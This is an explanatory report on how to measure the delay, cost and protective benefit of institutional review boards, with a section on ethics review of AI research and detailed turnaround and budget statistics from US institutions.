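# Measuring the Burden and Protective Benefit of Research Review

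## What does it mean for a research review system to work?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before the research starts. Many other countries call it a research ethics committee. Researchers send the board a protocol, which describes what they plan to do and what could go wrong. The United States has about 2,300 of these boards, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. Independent boards, which charge fees and belong to no research institution, reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021.

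Congress laid the foundation for US research review with the National Research Act of 1974, two years after the Associated Press exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service enrolled hundreds of African American men to record the course of syphilis. For almost three decades after penicillin became the standard treatment, the Service did not offer it to the men who were ill. A commission created under the act wrote the Belmont Report (1979). The report's principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice underlie the Common Rule, the regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services and 19 other federal bodies now follow.

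### How a board reviews a study

The amount of scrutiny depends mainly on risk. The benchmark is "minimal risk", which means that the harm or discomfort a participant can expect is no likelier and no greater than in daily life or a routine medical or psychological examination. US practice has three levels:

- Exempt review is an administrative check that a study falls into a category the Common Rule leaves out, such as an anonymous survey. Federal guidance advises that someone other than the researcher should make this call.
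- Expedited review covers listed kinds of minimal-risk research. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to reform the system, gives interviews, cheek swabs and small blood draws as examples. The chair or an experienced member reads the protocol without calling a meeting.
- Full-board review covers riskier work, including trials of new treatments. A majority of the board must meet, with at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific, and approval takes a majority of those present.

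A board can approve a study, require modifications (changes the researcher must make to secure approval) or refuse it. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or require modifications, but under the Common Rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, only the full board can refuse one. The board must then give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. To approve a study, the board has to find, among other things, that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that people will give informed consent. After approval, the board can still suspend a study that departs from the approved plan or causes unexpected serious harm.

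### Burden and protective benefit

Burden and protective benefit both matter in judging a research review system. The same is true for any review body, meaning any board or office whose approval or advice a project needs, in medicine or in AI. Burden is the delay, expense, and staff and researcher time that review takes, plus the research it makes worse or prevents. Protective benefit is the harm that would have happened without review but that review prevented.

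By that definition, review gets credit only for harm that nothing else would have prevented. Suppose a drug trial's protocol sets the top dose so high that six participants would suffer kidney damage, and the board notices and lowers the dose. The protective benefit is six prevented cases, provided nobody else would have caught the mistake. If the hospital pharmacist would have stopped the prescription anyway, the benefit is zero, however carefully the board read the protocol. The benefit therefore depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same research without review, which nobody can observe.

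Some of the benefit also arises before a board reads a protocol. Coleman and Bouësseau, in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working* (2008), point out that in a country that has had no oversight, merely requiring researchers to submit a protocol gives them a reason to write one, and requiring them to document consent makes them less likely to enroll people without asking. The burden also includes any studies that researchers never propose because they expect a year of correspondence.

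### Two errors, one of them mostly invisible

A review board can make two kinds of error: it can approve research that will do harm, or it can block or spoil research that should have gone ahead. In 2007 the law professor David Hyman, a critic of IRBs, called a wrongly approved study a false positive and a wrongly blocked one a false negative. Readers who think of the board as a detector of bad research will expect the opposite labels, so "wrongful approval" and "wrongful obstruction" are clearer terms.

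Boards trade these errors against each other. A board that screens every protocol exhaustively will approve fewer harmful studies than a quick board, but it will obstruct more good ones and delay them all. Hyman's rule is to minimize the combined total of harm from errors and the cost of administration, with no preference for one error over the other so long as the harms are symmetrical. That condition does not hold for someone who thinks it worse to injure a volunteer who trusted the researcher than to leave a stranger without a future treatment. Such a person will accept a good deal of obstruction to avoid one wrongful approval, and no data on IRBs will settle whether they are right.

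Hyman's scheme is also a little too simple for real boards, since it sorts studies into approved and not approved, and boards can also require modifications. A modification can remove a danger, but it can also miss the danger while fixing something trivial, or make the study worse, and still look like diligence in the board's records.

Hyman argues that the whole system is distorted because only wrongful approvals get noticed. When a participant dies, there are lawsuits, headlines and government investigations, and hindsight makes a close decision look like an obvious mistake. Wrongful obstruction harms both researchers and patients, but researchers have little reason to complain because they will need the same board's approval for their next project. The patients whom the research might have helped are scattered and usually don't know it was ever proposed. IFP uses the phrase "invisible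 graveyard" for people who die while useful research is delayed.

An official who is blamed for one kind of error but not the other will try harder to avoid the first. Hyman cites an example from Henry Miller, who led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) team reviewing recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average was more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." IRBs came under similar pressure between 1998 and 2002, when, by IFP's account, the government suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities for failing to follow proper IRB practice, and universities responded by hiring compliance staff.

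Even wrongful approval is only visible some of the time. Luke Gelinas, a senior chair at the independent IRB Advarra, explains why in *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), the record of an October webinar held by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the FDA, the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs. A careless board may approve a dangerous study in which, by luck, nobody gets hurt, and a careful board may approve a sound study in which somebody does, because risk never falls to zero. Judging reviews by the number of injuries will therefore make some good reviews look bad and some bad ones look good.

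Successes are at least as hard to see. When a board lowers the dose and nobody's kidneys fail, the record shows an uneventful trial. AEREO's *The Problem*, a statement by the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight, says that researchers have studied the burdens of review well and its benefits hardly at all, partly because actual harm is easier to document than prevented harm.

### Structure, process and outcome

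Medicine faced a version of this problem earlier, in trying to tell good care from bad. The standard vocabulary comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian, whose 1966 paper *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005) separates three things an assessor can look at. Berwick and Fox (2016), in an anniversary essay with the same title, judged them still central to the field.

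Structure is the setting in which the work happens, including the staff, their qualifications, the equipment, and the organization. For an IRB, it includes whether the board has a member who understands the science in the protocols it receives. Structure is easy to check, but Donabedian thought the link from good structure to good care was often not well established.

Process is what people do. A process measure for an IRB might record whether the board discussed how to reduce a study's risks before it voted, or how many days it took to decide. Donabedian thought process measures were less stable and less final than outcomes, but sometimes more relevant to his question of whether doctors were applying existing medical knowledge.

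Outcome is what then happens to people. For an IRB, that could be the rate of serious injuries in approved studies, or the share of participants who understood what they had agreed to. Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of quality, but he also noted that they have many causes besides care, that they can take decades to appear, and that a bad outcome does not show which step went wrong. Coleman and Bouësseau point out that injuries may rise after a country sets up a review committee simply because researchers have moved on to more serious diseases, where greater risks are justified.

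The distinction matters because a good score on structure or process is easy to mistake for protection. As Coleman and Bouësseau observe, minutes may show that a board considered a study's risks without showing that it weighed them well. A consent form can contain every required fact and still not help its readers understand the study. Yet most existing measures do not assess outcomes. Abdirisak's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* summarizes a study of ten instruments for rating IRBs, eight of which had no way to assess what happened to participants.

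### Efficiency and effectiveness

Turnaround time, the number of days from submission to decision, is the figure that boards most readily collect, and it measures efficiency. AEREO's *Effectiveness vs Efficiency* firmly distinguishes this from effectiveness, which is whether review achieves the results it exists for and can't be judged from the speed of a decision. A board that approved everything on the day it arrived would have an excellent turnaround time but no protective benefit beyond whatever the paperwork deterred. A slow decision isn't evidence of careful review either, since a protocol can sit in a queue for two months without anyone reading it.

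Efficiency still matters. Delay is a large part of burden, and a system that imposes ten times the burden needed to protect people is a poor one. But efficiency and protection need to be measured separately, because an improvement in one is not an improvement in the other.

What, then, are the results that review exists for? Holly Taylor, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health who co-chairs AEREO, named four at the 2024 webinar:

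- protected participants and communities
- socially valuable research
- a culture of ethical concern at the institution
- public trust in research, which she called the "Holy Grail"

AEREO's own list has five aims, with justice in research as a separate item. Taylor conceded that such aims are amorphous and hard to turn into measures.

The four goals also differ in kind. Protection of participants is protective benefit in the strict sense. Including socially valuable research as a goal makes wrongful obstruction count as a failure, because a board that refused every study would protect every participant but allow no valuable research. An ethical culture matters largely because it affects what researchers do when no board is watching. Public trust is the hardest of the four to interpret, since people can trust a system that protects nobody and lose faith in a good one after a single scandal.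 It is useful to an evaluator only alongside evidence that the trust is deserved.

Gelinas proposed judging a board by its reasoning rather than by outcomes, asking whether the information it had justified its finding that the study met the regulatory criteria. This is fair to board members, who cannot control what a research team does afterwards, but it is less useful for deciding whether the regime is worth its burden. Every board could apply the criteria correctly while the criteria themselves did little to prevent injuries, and OHRP and FDA acknowledge that no validated measure of protection exists to rule this out.

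### When the research is on AI

Most AI research never reaches an IRB. The Common Rule covers living people about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or by using identifiable private records, and training and testing a model often involves no such people. Under the rule, boards also should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) write in *ESR* that IRBs look at risks to human subjects but not at risks to human society. They describe a Stanford panel, the Ethics and Society Review, that set out to fill this gap by making its review a condition of grant money.

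A review body for AI research might examine whether a project will produce a model with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. It might also look for harm to users or third parties. Bernstein and colleagues imagine a system for keeping students enrolled that learns to focus on those likely to stay anyway, because that is easiest, at the expense of those most at risk of leaving. The review body might also ask what others could do with the published results. In another of their examples, an authoritarian state could use facial recognition to track down dissidents even if the technology works equally well on every group.

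The people at risk in these cases are mostly outsiders who signed no consent form, so informed consent, on which IRBs spend much of their effort, does not protect them. A medical board can find a study's participants to learn how they fared, but there is no list of these outsiders.

The timing of harm differs too. An AI agent that researchers let loose on live websites can hurt strangers the same day, but much of the harm that worries people would be rare, large and late, and caused by someone who had no part in the research. Its rarity alone means that counting disasters can't show whether a panel works. The Stanford panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. If one such proposal in a thousand led to a disaster, a panel that did nothing would still have a 96% chance of a year without one, and at that rate its first would take about 24 years on average. Reviewers also have less chance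 to limit harm that comes late. An IRB that sees injuries can suspend the trial and spare the remaining participants, but nobody can recall a published method.

In medicine, an injured participant makes a wrongful approval visible, and fear of that visibility makes review boards more cautious. In AI research, a wrongful approval may stay as hidden as a wrongful obstruction, for years or permanently. Then only the researcher who wants to proceed is sure to complain, and a review body that responds to complaints could drift toward approving too much.

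## How long does review take, and how should delay be measured?

Boards disagree about when turnaround time starts and ends, and about which days in between to count. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, notes that neither the start nor the end has an accepted standard. Even among commercial boards, turnaround time may start when an application arrives, when staff judge it complete, or when a board member confirms that it is. So a researcher told that one board takes 20 days and another 60 can't tell which is faster without knowing how each board counts.

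### Starting, stopping and pausing the clock

Institutions often start counting review time later than a researcher would expect. At the Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC), an application counts as received only once the department's reviewers have signed off, so a researcher can submit it and still miss the board's deadline. Fred Hutch's *IRB Turnaround Times* (2023) covers only complete submissions and counts in business days, so 30 days means six weeks.

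The choice of end point matters just as much, because an office can accurately report a shorter time by counting only the days to first review. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) gives the time to both the board's first review and its approval for full-board studies. Between October and December 2024, the median was 9 days to first review and 39 days to approval.

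Institutions also differ in whether they count the days a board spends waiting for a researcher to respond to requested changes. Stanford's *IRB Turnaround Times* include them. According to Florida State University's *ACUC Review Time Data*, the university's animal research committee counts only the days a protocol spends in review when it measures itself against its goals. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *HRPO / IRB Performance Metrics* include the average both ways. This is the most useful practice, because researchers can use the total to estimate when a study can begin, and managers can use the board's own share to decide whether to hire more staff.

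An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Five studies go through the same board, and all five win approval.

| Study | Days awaiting department sign-off | Days with the board | Days with the researcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| D | 9 | 25 | 21 | 55 |
| E | 10 | 35 | 135 | 180 |

A researcher complaining to the dean counts every day since submission, takes the mean, and gets 60 days. The dean's office takes the median of the same counts and gets 35. The board counts only the days it had the files and gets 20. All three calculations are correct, but the next applicant couldn't tell from any of them that one study in five took six months.

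### Means, medians and the long tail

A few studies take a year to review, which pulls the mean review time far above the median. At Indiana University, full-board reviews between July and September 2024 took a mean of 37 days and a median of 14.

Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the question. The median describes the typical study, so it helps a researcher plan a project. The mean is better for measuring the total burden of review, because multiplying it by the number of studies gives the total days of delay. The median would stay the same even if the slowest tenth of a board's reviews took twice as long.

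Rosenfeld objects to relying on either. A single number makes boards easy to compare, but the full distribution would show whether a board is slow with complex studies or with one category, such as medical devices, and the outliers would show where review goes badly wrong. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* gives part of the distribution. Its medical campus completed 32 expedited reviews of new studies in the third quarter of 2026, with a median of 5 days. Three-quarters finished within 11 days, but the slowest took 108. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarterly Dashboard Q2 2026* (2026) charts every approved project separately, divided into the stages it passed through. The median for expedited studies was 32 days and the mean 51, and the chart's scale extends to 800 days to fit the slowest projects.

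Examining the slowest reviews can reveal a cause of delay that averages hide. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, analyzed 807 clinical trials that boards at five University of California campuses approved in 2014. They timed the office's preparation and the committee's review separately. Three of the 15 committees handled 30% of the studies but produced 82% of the outliers in committee review. Those three had a median of 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other twelve.

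Review times can also be misleading when they are based on few studies. VCU's *HRPP Metrics for January* (2026), which covers the first three months of the year at Virginia Commonwealth University, reports full-board medians of 41 days for February, based on four studies, and 31.5 days for March, based on two. The annual figures in the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025) appear to be averages of quarterly medians, so a quarter with a few slow studies counts as much as a busy one. Michigan's board for health and behavioral sciences reported 157.5 days for full-committee review in fiscal 2022 and 62 days the year after, a drop that is hard to interpret without knowing how many studies were reviewed.

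### The files that go missing

Most published times cover only studies that a board has approved, which leaves out some of the worst delays. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports a mean approval time of 39 business days at the sites of eMERGE, a US genomics network, but excludes a protocol that was still without approval after seven months and two resubmissions. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* excludes 47 of its 309 protocols from the analysis of times because they were still pending. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*, which used records from 1994, set aside 16 protocols that committees rejected and 48 that researchers withdrew before approval, so its times omit any long delays that led researchers to withdraw.

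The same omission can create a false trend. If a board groups studies by month of submission and publishes in early April, its March figure will include only reviews that took about a month or less, because the slower ones aren't finished. March will therefore always look fast. VCU's median for exempt and expedited studies fell from 43 days in January 2026 to 34.5 in February and 18 in March. If those are months of submission, which VCU doesn't specify, some or all of the improvement may not be real.

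The California study has a similar weakness. Caligiuri and colleagues report that the median time to approval fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 by the third, and they attribute the drop to monthly feedback given to the boards. But their sample included only trials that a board received and approved in 2014, so a trial that arrived in January had almost twelve months to qualify, while one that arrived in September had less than four. (The quarters must refer to when trials arrived, because a trial received and approved between January and March could not have taken 103 days.) Feedback may well have helped, but the median would have fallen somewhat without it, because the selection rule excluded more of the slow reviews among later arrivals.

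Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. The standard remedy is to keep every patient in the analysis and count an unfinished case as "at least this long". For a review board, that means following every submission from a given month and plotting the share still waiting after 10 days, 20 days and so on.

*Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* used this method to study seven US sites that introduced or changed a separate scientific review. It kept unapproved protocols in the analysis, 64 from the baseline period and 109 from the later one. In both periods, about 40% of protocols were approved within 22 days. Only the other 60% took longer in the later period, which a mean would not have shown.

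### What the figures show

The most careful US measurements come from hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Analysts took a random sample of 277 protocols from ten of the VA's largest boards, read the dates off the original records, and found that review took a mean of 112 days. Few of the boards came near the 60 days an expert panel had recommended. Although all ten belonged to the same department, the slowest took about 100 days longer than the fastest after adjustment for the level of review.

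The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) collects review times from the organizations it accredits. Its 2022 medians, which Indiana University prints beside its own results, were 42 days for full-board review, 18 for expedited and 10 for exempt. AAHRPP has since released a 2023 edition of its *Metrics on HRPP Performance*. Relias Media's *Data driven* reports an earlier AAHRPP average of nearly 49 days for full-board approval. That figure is a mean, so its difference from the 2022 median doesn't show that accredited boards have become faster.

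Recent medians from individual universities are mostly shorter than the VA's mean, but they vary widely:

| Board and period | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited organizations, 2022 | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| Indiana University, January to March 2025 | 23 | 17 | 11 |
| University of Michigan, medical board, fiscal 2025 | 57 | 27 | 14 |
| University of Michigan, health and behavioral board, fiscal 2025 | 55 | 33 | 10.5 |
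| Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, 2025 | 73 | 45 | not given |
| Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, April to June 2026 | 49 | 32 | not given |
| Boston University, medical campus, July to September 2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |

These review times are a poor basis for ranking institutions because they were measured differently and cover different kinds of studies. Hospitals adjust their results for how sick their patients are, but as Rosenfeld notes, review boards have no equivalent score for how complex a protocol is. A medical school running first-in-human trials ought to be slower than one that mainly reviews chart studies.

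An institution's published figure for a given year can later change. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB 2024 Annual Dashboard* gave a mean of 77 days for full-board studies, based on 169 approvals. The school's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* gave a 2024 mean of 85 days for the same number of approvals, and a 2025 mean of 93. The board therefore slowed down by either 8 or 16 days, depending on which 2024 figure is right, and neither dashboard includes an explanation for the difference. The most likely cause is a change in what the school counts. A board that changes its definition should recalculate earlier years and tell readers it has done so.

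### Where the days go

A large part of the wait happens outside the board, though researchers tend to blame the board for all of it. At Mount Sinai in 2025, full-board studies spent an average of 44 days with the review office and 49 with other people, including the study team, the sponsor and other hospital offices. In the Mozambique records, the longest step was the researcher's reply to the committee's comments, which took 36 days on average. The committee then needed only 3 more days to give its final approval. At one large VA medical center, analysts traced all 103 protocols submitted between mid-2009 and mid-2011 and found that slow replies from researchers caused 80% of the extreme delays.

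The time researchers take to reply to a board isn't all their fault, because it depends partly on what the board asked for. A letter with two clear requests might take an afternoon to answer, while one with thirty, some of them contradictory, could take a month. In the French data, the median time to approval was 16 days when the committee asked for no changes, 27 when it wanted minor changes and 48 when it wanted major ones. Whether those changes were worth making is a separate question. But if a board leaves researchers' time out of the review times it reports, it also leaves out delay caused by its own requests.

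Other offices also add to the wait. At the ten VA boards, exempt studies took about as long as full-board studies, but those times included review by a separate research and development committee. With that committee's time subtracted, exempt reviews were 21 days shorter. Caligiuri and colleagues found similar delays in California, where trials often need a biosafety review or an analysis of which costs Medicare will cover. At two campuses, half the trials needed three or more of these additional reviews, and the median approval took 85 days. At the other three campuses, only 15% did, and the median was 58 days. The gap also appeared among late-stage multisite trials, which suggests that the campuses were interpreting the same policies differently.

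Some of the delay comes before submission, so measuring only the time from submission to approval misses it. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality-improvement study through 14 boards. The boards took 14 days on average to approve it, but the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit it, perhaps because they couldn't work out how the rules applied. In the eMERGE network, preparing the application took a mean of 100 days. The site with the quickest approval, 11 business days, had spent several years discussing the plan with a group that included the board's leaders.

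Some preparation time goes into designing a better study, so not all of it is burden. But an evaluator who wants to measure the full delay should ask researchers when they began writing the application, because the board's records won't include that date.

### Did single review make multisite studies faster?

A study that runs at 30 hospitals used to need approval from as many as 30 boards, each reading much the same protocol. Letting one board decide for all the sites avoids this duplication. In 2016, the National Institutes of Health began to expect a single board for the multisite studies it funds. According to GAO, a single board became a requirement in 2020 for research that the Department of Health and Human Services supports at more than one institution.

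Medical Xpress (2009) reported an early comparison in which research sites affiliated with the National Cancer Institute's central board finished local review about 34 days faster than sites that relied on their own boards. This is only an association, and hospitals that readily hand over their review may be quicker at paperwork generally.

More recent comparisons are less encouraging, and their results depend heavily on which steps are timed. *The efficiency of single institutional review board review* compared trials at the same six main sites of a reproductive medicine network before and after the change. The mean time for the board's own step fell from 66.7 days to 24, but the mean total time rose to more than 111 days because each institution still had local requirements on top of the single board's approval.

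The largest recent comparison found no clear difference in speed between single and local review. Kohlmann, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of institutional review board models and study efficiency*, examined 110 sites that had chosen between the two models in ECHO, a US research program on children's health. The median time from submission to approval was 19 days with a single board and 20 with a local one. The median time from receiving the regulatory documents to enrolling the first participant was 191 days with a single board and 243 with a local one, but the sites varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. ECHO was also an observational study, and local boards may take much longer to review a risky drug trial, in which case a single board could save more time.

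The lost time seems to go into reliance, the process by which an institution agrees to accept another board's decision. The institution has to check the arrangement, supply information about local laws and patients, and often still complete its own side reviews. At Mount Sinai in 2025, confirming reliance took a mean of 43 days, and the final letter came after 93, the same as the mean for the school's own full-board reviews. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* found the longest waits at sites using SMART IRB, a standard agreement meant to make reliance easy. Sites at major research universities were also about 100 days slower than others to get the single board's approval, so the longer waits may be due to bureaucracy at the institutions that use the agreement.

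Delays appear to shorten with practice. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* reports that the median time between inviting a site to rely on the Trial Innovation Network's single boards and receiving its application fell from 147 days in 2018 to 95 in 2021. About three months still typically passed before a site's review began. Single review probably reduces duplicate reading, but the evidence that it gets studies started sooner is weak. A fair test would time each site from the day it receives the protocol to the day it may enroll someone.

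### What happens when boards are judged by speed

Measuring speed has done some good. Rosenfeld credits commercial boards, which competed for industry clients partly on responsiveness, with raising expectations and improving administration across the field. A board has little reason to answer quickly if nobody sees its review times, particularly since, as Hyman argued, researchers are reluctant to complain.

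A target for review time can reward something other than a shorter wait. A board judged on the days it holds a file can stop its clock by sending the file back with a small question. Florida State's animal committee sensibly counts only its own days, because it can't control how fast researchers reply, but this measure leaves that loophole open. If a board is judged on total days instead, it can save two weeks by not asking a question that it ought to ask. Caligiuri and colleagues, whose study was by and for the directors of such boards, warn that some protocols need revision and that the resulting delay can be entirely appropriate.

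Rules about inactive files can lower the average review time without making review any faster. The Human Subjects Office's *July 2024 IRB Connection Newsletter* (2024), from the University of Iowa, describes a rule under which the system withdraws a form after 60 days without a response. One stated purpose is "more accurate metrics" for review time. This is reasonable, because a file that its owner has forgotten isn't really waiting for the board. But in the invented example, the rule would remove Study E, whose researcher took 135 days to reply, and the mean would fall from 60 days to 30 although nobody got an answer any sooner. If the researcher then resubmitted and won approval in 10 days, Study E would count as one of the fastest files of the year and the mean would fall to 26. A board can avoid this by publishing how many files it closed and by dating any resubmission from the original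 application.

A report of a large drop in review time should separate the time a study spends with the review office from the time it spends with everyone else. Huron's *IRB Penn State Case Study* reports that average days from submission to approval at Penn State fell by 46% for both expedited and full-board review after the university overhauled its system. One reason for caution is that Huron is a consulting firm advertising its work. Another is that a total can fall because staff work faster, researchers answer faster, or stale files disappear. The two parts can also move in opposite directions. At Mount Sinai, the yearly re-approval of expedited studies took the office 11 days on average in 2025, down from 14, while the time spent with everyone else rose from 17 days to 18. Penn State's *Step 4*, a guide for applicants, now gives researchers 30 days to respond to a request for clarification.

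Researchers' opinions are a useful but limited check on measures of delay. Boston University sends a short survey to the lead researcher after each decision on a new study. In 91% of responses from the first half of 2026, the researcher agreed that the review time was acceptable. The survey misses people who withdrew before a decision or never applied.

The most serious worry is that deadlines make decisions worse. The best-known evidence comes from drug approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has committed to target dates for its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved shortly before those dates later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers published a correction, so the original effect size deserves little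 weight.

The interpretation is also debatable. Reviewers rushing to meet a deadline may miss problems, but difficult drugs may also take up all the available time and cause more problems later, even if the FDA doesn't rush. Drugs approved just after the deadline are a better comparison than quick approvals, because many of the late ones were also difficult and their reviewers had let the deadline pass. Research boards also differ from the FDA in that their targets are mostly internal and missing one has little consequence. Still, the hypothesis that rushing makes reviewers miss problems would be easy to test on any board that has a target.

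The board would plot its decisions by day and look for a cluster just before the target date. It would then compare the studies in that cluster with the rest for problems found later, such as unexpected injuries or emergency changes to the protocol. The board could keep its target with less worry if the late approvals had no worse problems than the others. If they did have worse problems, it would need to compare them with equally complex studies approved earlier before attributing the difference to the deadline.

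## What does review cost, and how much research does it stop?

IFP considers delay the largest burden that boards place on researchers. The other burdens fall on different people, and only some appear in budgets.

| Cost | Who bears it | Does it appear in a budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the board | The university or hospital, partly repaid through overhead on grants | Yes, except for unpaid members' time |
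| Researchers' time | Researchers, their employers and their grants | Not as a separate item |
| Fees, consultants and accreditation | Companies that sponsor trials often pay the review fees; institutions pay for accreditation | Yes, spread over several budgets |
| Research changed, dropped or never proposed | Researchers, and anyone the results would have helped | No |

Overhead is a percentage that universities add to each grant for shared expenses such as buildings, libraries and compliance staff. Universities pool this money, so researchers can't find out how much their own grants contribute to the review board. Masucci (2025) points out in *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* that the government also caps what it repays for administration, so institutions pay the rest.

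Participants also give up time. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* counts the effort of understanding long consent forms among the burdens of review. Undark's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say* describes a cancer patient whose consent form for an antibody trial was 23 pages long. Boards aren't solely responsible for the length of these forms. Drug companies and universities often want them to be legal documents, according to Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist who directs Columbia University's master's program in bioethics.

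### What a board costs to run

The most detailed estimate comes from a 2002 survey of 63 US academic medical centers by the bioethicist Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues, published in 2005. According to Relias Media's *IRB costs are greater than previous estimates*, the median cost of running a center's IRB was $741,920 a year, ranging from $171,014 to $4.7 million. The researchers asked who did the work and for how long, then multiplied the hours by the average cost of employing someone with those qualifications, so the estimate includes labor that doesn't appear in any budget. Board members' time had a median value of $219,349, second only to staff salaries at $463,107, even though members were unpaid at 43% of the centers.

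Board staff spent 27% of their time reviewing protocols and 29% on general administration. Although expedited review involves lighter scrutiny, it cost more per protocol on average than full-board review. Sugarman attributed this to the high cost of expedited reviewers' time.

Surveys of review costs depend on institutions' own estimates of hours. In *Determining the Costs of Institutional Review Boards*, Speckman and colleagues checked one such survey by visiting some of the institutions. They found no statistically significant difference in total cost between the survey and the visits, but the separate figures for staff and for board members did differ. The survey's total is therefore more reliable than its split between staff and board members, although a check at only some institutions could have missed a moderate error in the total.

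Reviews cost far more at small boards than at large ones. Todd Wagner, a health economist at the VA, and colleagues surveyed 81 boards at VA and affiliated hospitals for a study published in 2004. The cost per action, meaning a review of any kind, was $2,781 at boards that handled up to 151 actions a year and $187 at boards that handled more than 1,637, according to Relias Media's *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability*.

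Some of that saving may come from less careful reading. Margaret Byrne, a health economist at the University of Miami, and colleagues reported in 2006 that members of high-volume boards spent about a third less time on each protocol than members of low-volume boards. Staff spent a third as much time on protocol review as members did at some boards, and twelve times as much at others. Byrne's team couldn't tell which boards were efficient and which were hurried, because a bad review done wastefully can cost as much as a good one done efficiently.

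The accrediting body, AAHRPP (2022), reports a median IRB budget of $670,000 for accredited academic organizations in 2021, with 9.5 staff and 1,721 active studies. That is less than Sugarman's median, which is about $1.1 million at 2021 prices, but boards haven't necessarily become cheaper. AAHRPP's figure covers only budgets, which leave out much of board members' time because only about a third of these organizations pay their internal members.

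Cost also varies less with size in AAHRPP's data than in Wagner's. Dividing the median budget by the median number of studies gives roughly $690 per active study at organizations with up to 500 studies and $400 at those with more than 4,000. One reason may be that Wagner's smallest boards were tiny. Another may be that these figures are per active study, and a study can need several actions in a year or none.

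AAHRPP's budget figures can change implausibly from year to year. Relias Media's *New AAHRPP metrics show less IRB funding* (2011) reports that budgets at organizations with 101 to 500 protocols fell from $921,903 in 2009 to $325,404 in 2010. The drop is more likely to reflect a change in the organizations reporting than a 65% cut.

### Fees and accreditation

Many boards publish their review fees, so fees are easier to find than costs. Under West Virginia University's *Current Review Fees*, in effect since February 2026, initial review costs $3,000 for a full-board study, $1,750 for an expedited one and $1,000 for an exempt one. Fees for a full-board study with two renewals and four amendments would total $8,800 by the time it closed. The university also charges $2,000 when an outside board does the initial review, so a sponsor that uses one may pay both the board and the university.

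IFP compared the review fees that 44 research universities charge industry sponsors with those of three independent boards. The fees were broadly similar, although the independent boards charged more for renewals. For scale, the standard type of NIH research grant averaged $664,000 a year in 2025.

The fee for a review may be higher or lower than what the review costs. The fees that sponsors pay to a university's board help cover its running costs, so an evaluator who adds fees to running costs will count the same dollars twice.

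Accreditation by AAHRPP is voluntary. GAO puts the initial cost at about $13,000 to $91,000, depending on the number of active protocols, followed by $6,000 to $28,000 a year. At the 2024 prices in AAHRPP's *Application and Annual Fees*, an organization with 1,721 studies, the academic median, would pay $36,800 to apply and then $14,140 a year, about 2% of the median IRB budget. Preparing for the site visit may well cost more than that in staff time. OHRP and FDA officials told GAO that there is no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

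Spending on consultants is harder to estimate. The closest figure is the median of $13,347 for "outside services" in Sugarman's survey, which may include more than consulting.

### Researchers' time

The most recent US faculty workload survey was run in 2018 by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and federal agencies that tries to reduce paperwork. COGR's *Comment Letter to OSTP RFI Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) lists no later one. More than 11,000 researchers took part, according to Licitra in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*. They spent 44.3% of their research time on administrative requirements, or about 12 hours a week, up from 42.3% in the two earlier surveys.

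That 44.3% covers all the administrative work that comes with federal grants. IRB applications are only one part of that work, and only for some researchers, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of ethics review. Masucci, who co-chairs the partnership, reports that projects involving people or animals brought a heavier workload, but her figures don't separate human research from animal research. Animal research was the compliance area that respondents most wanted changed.

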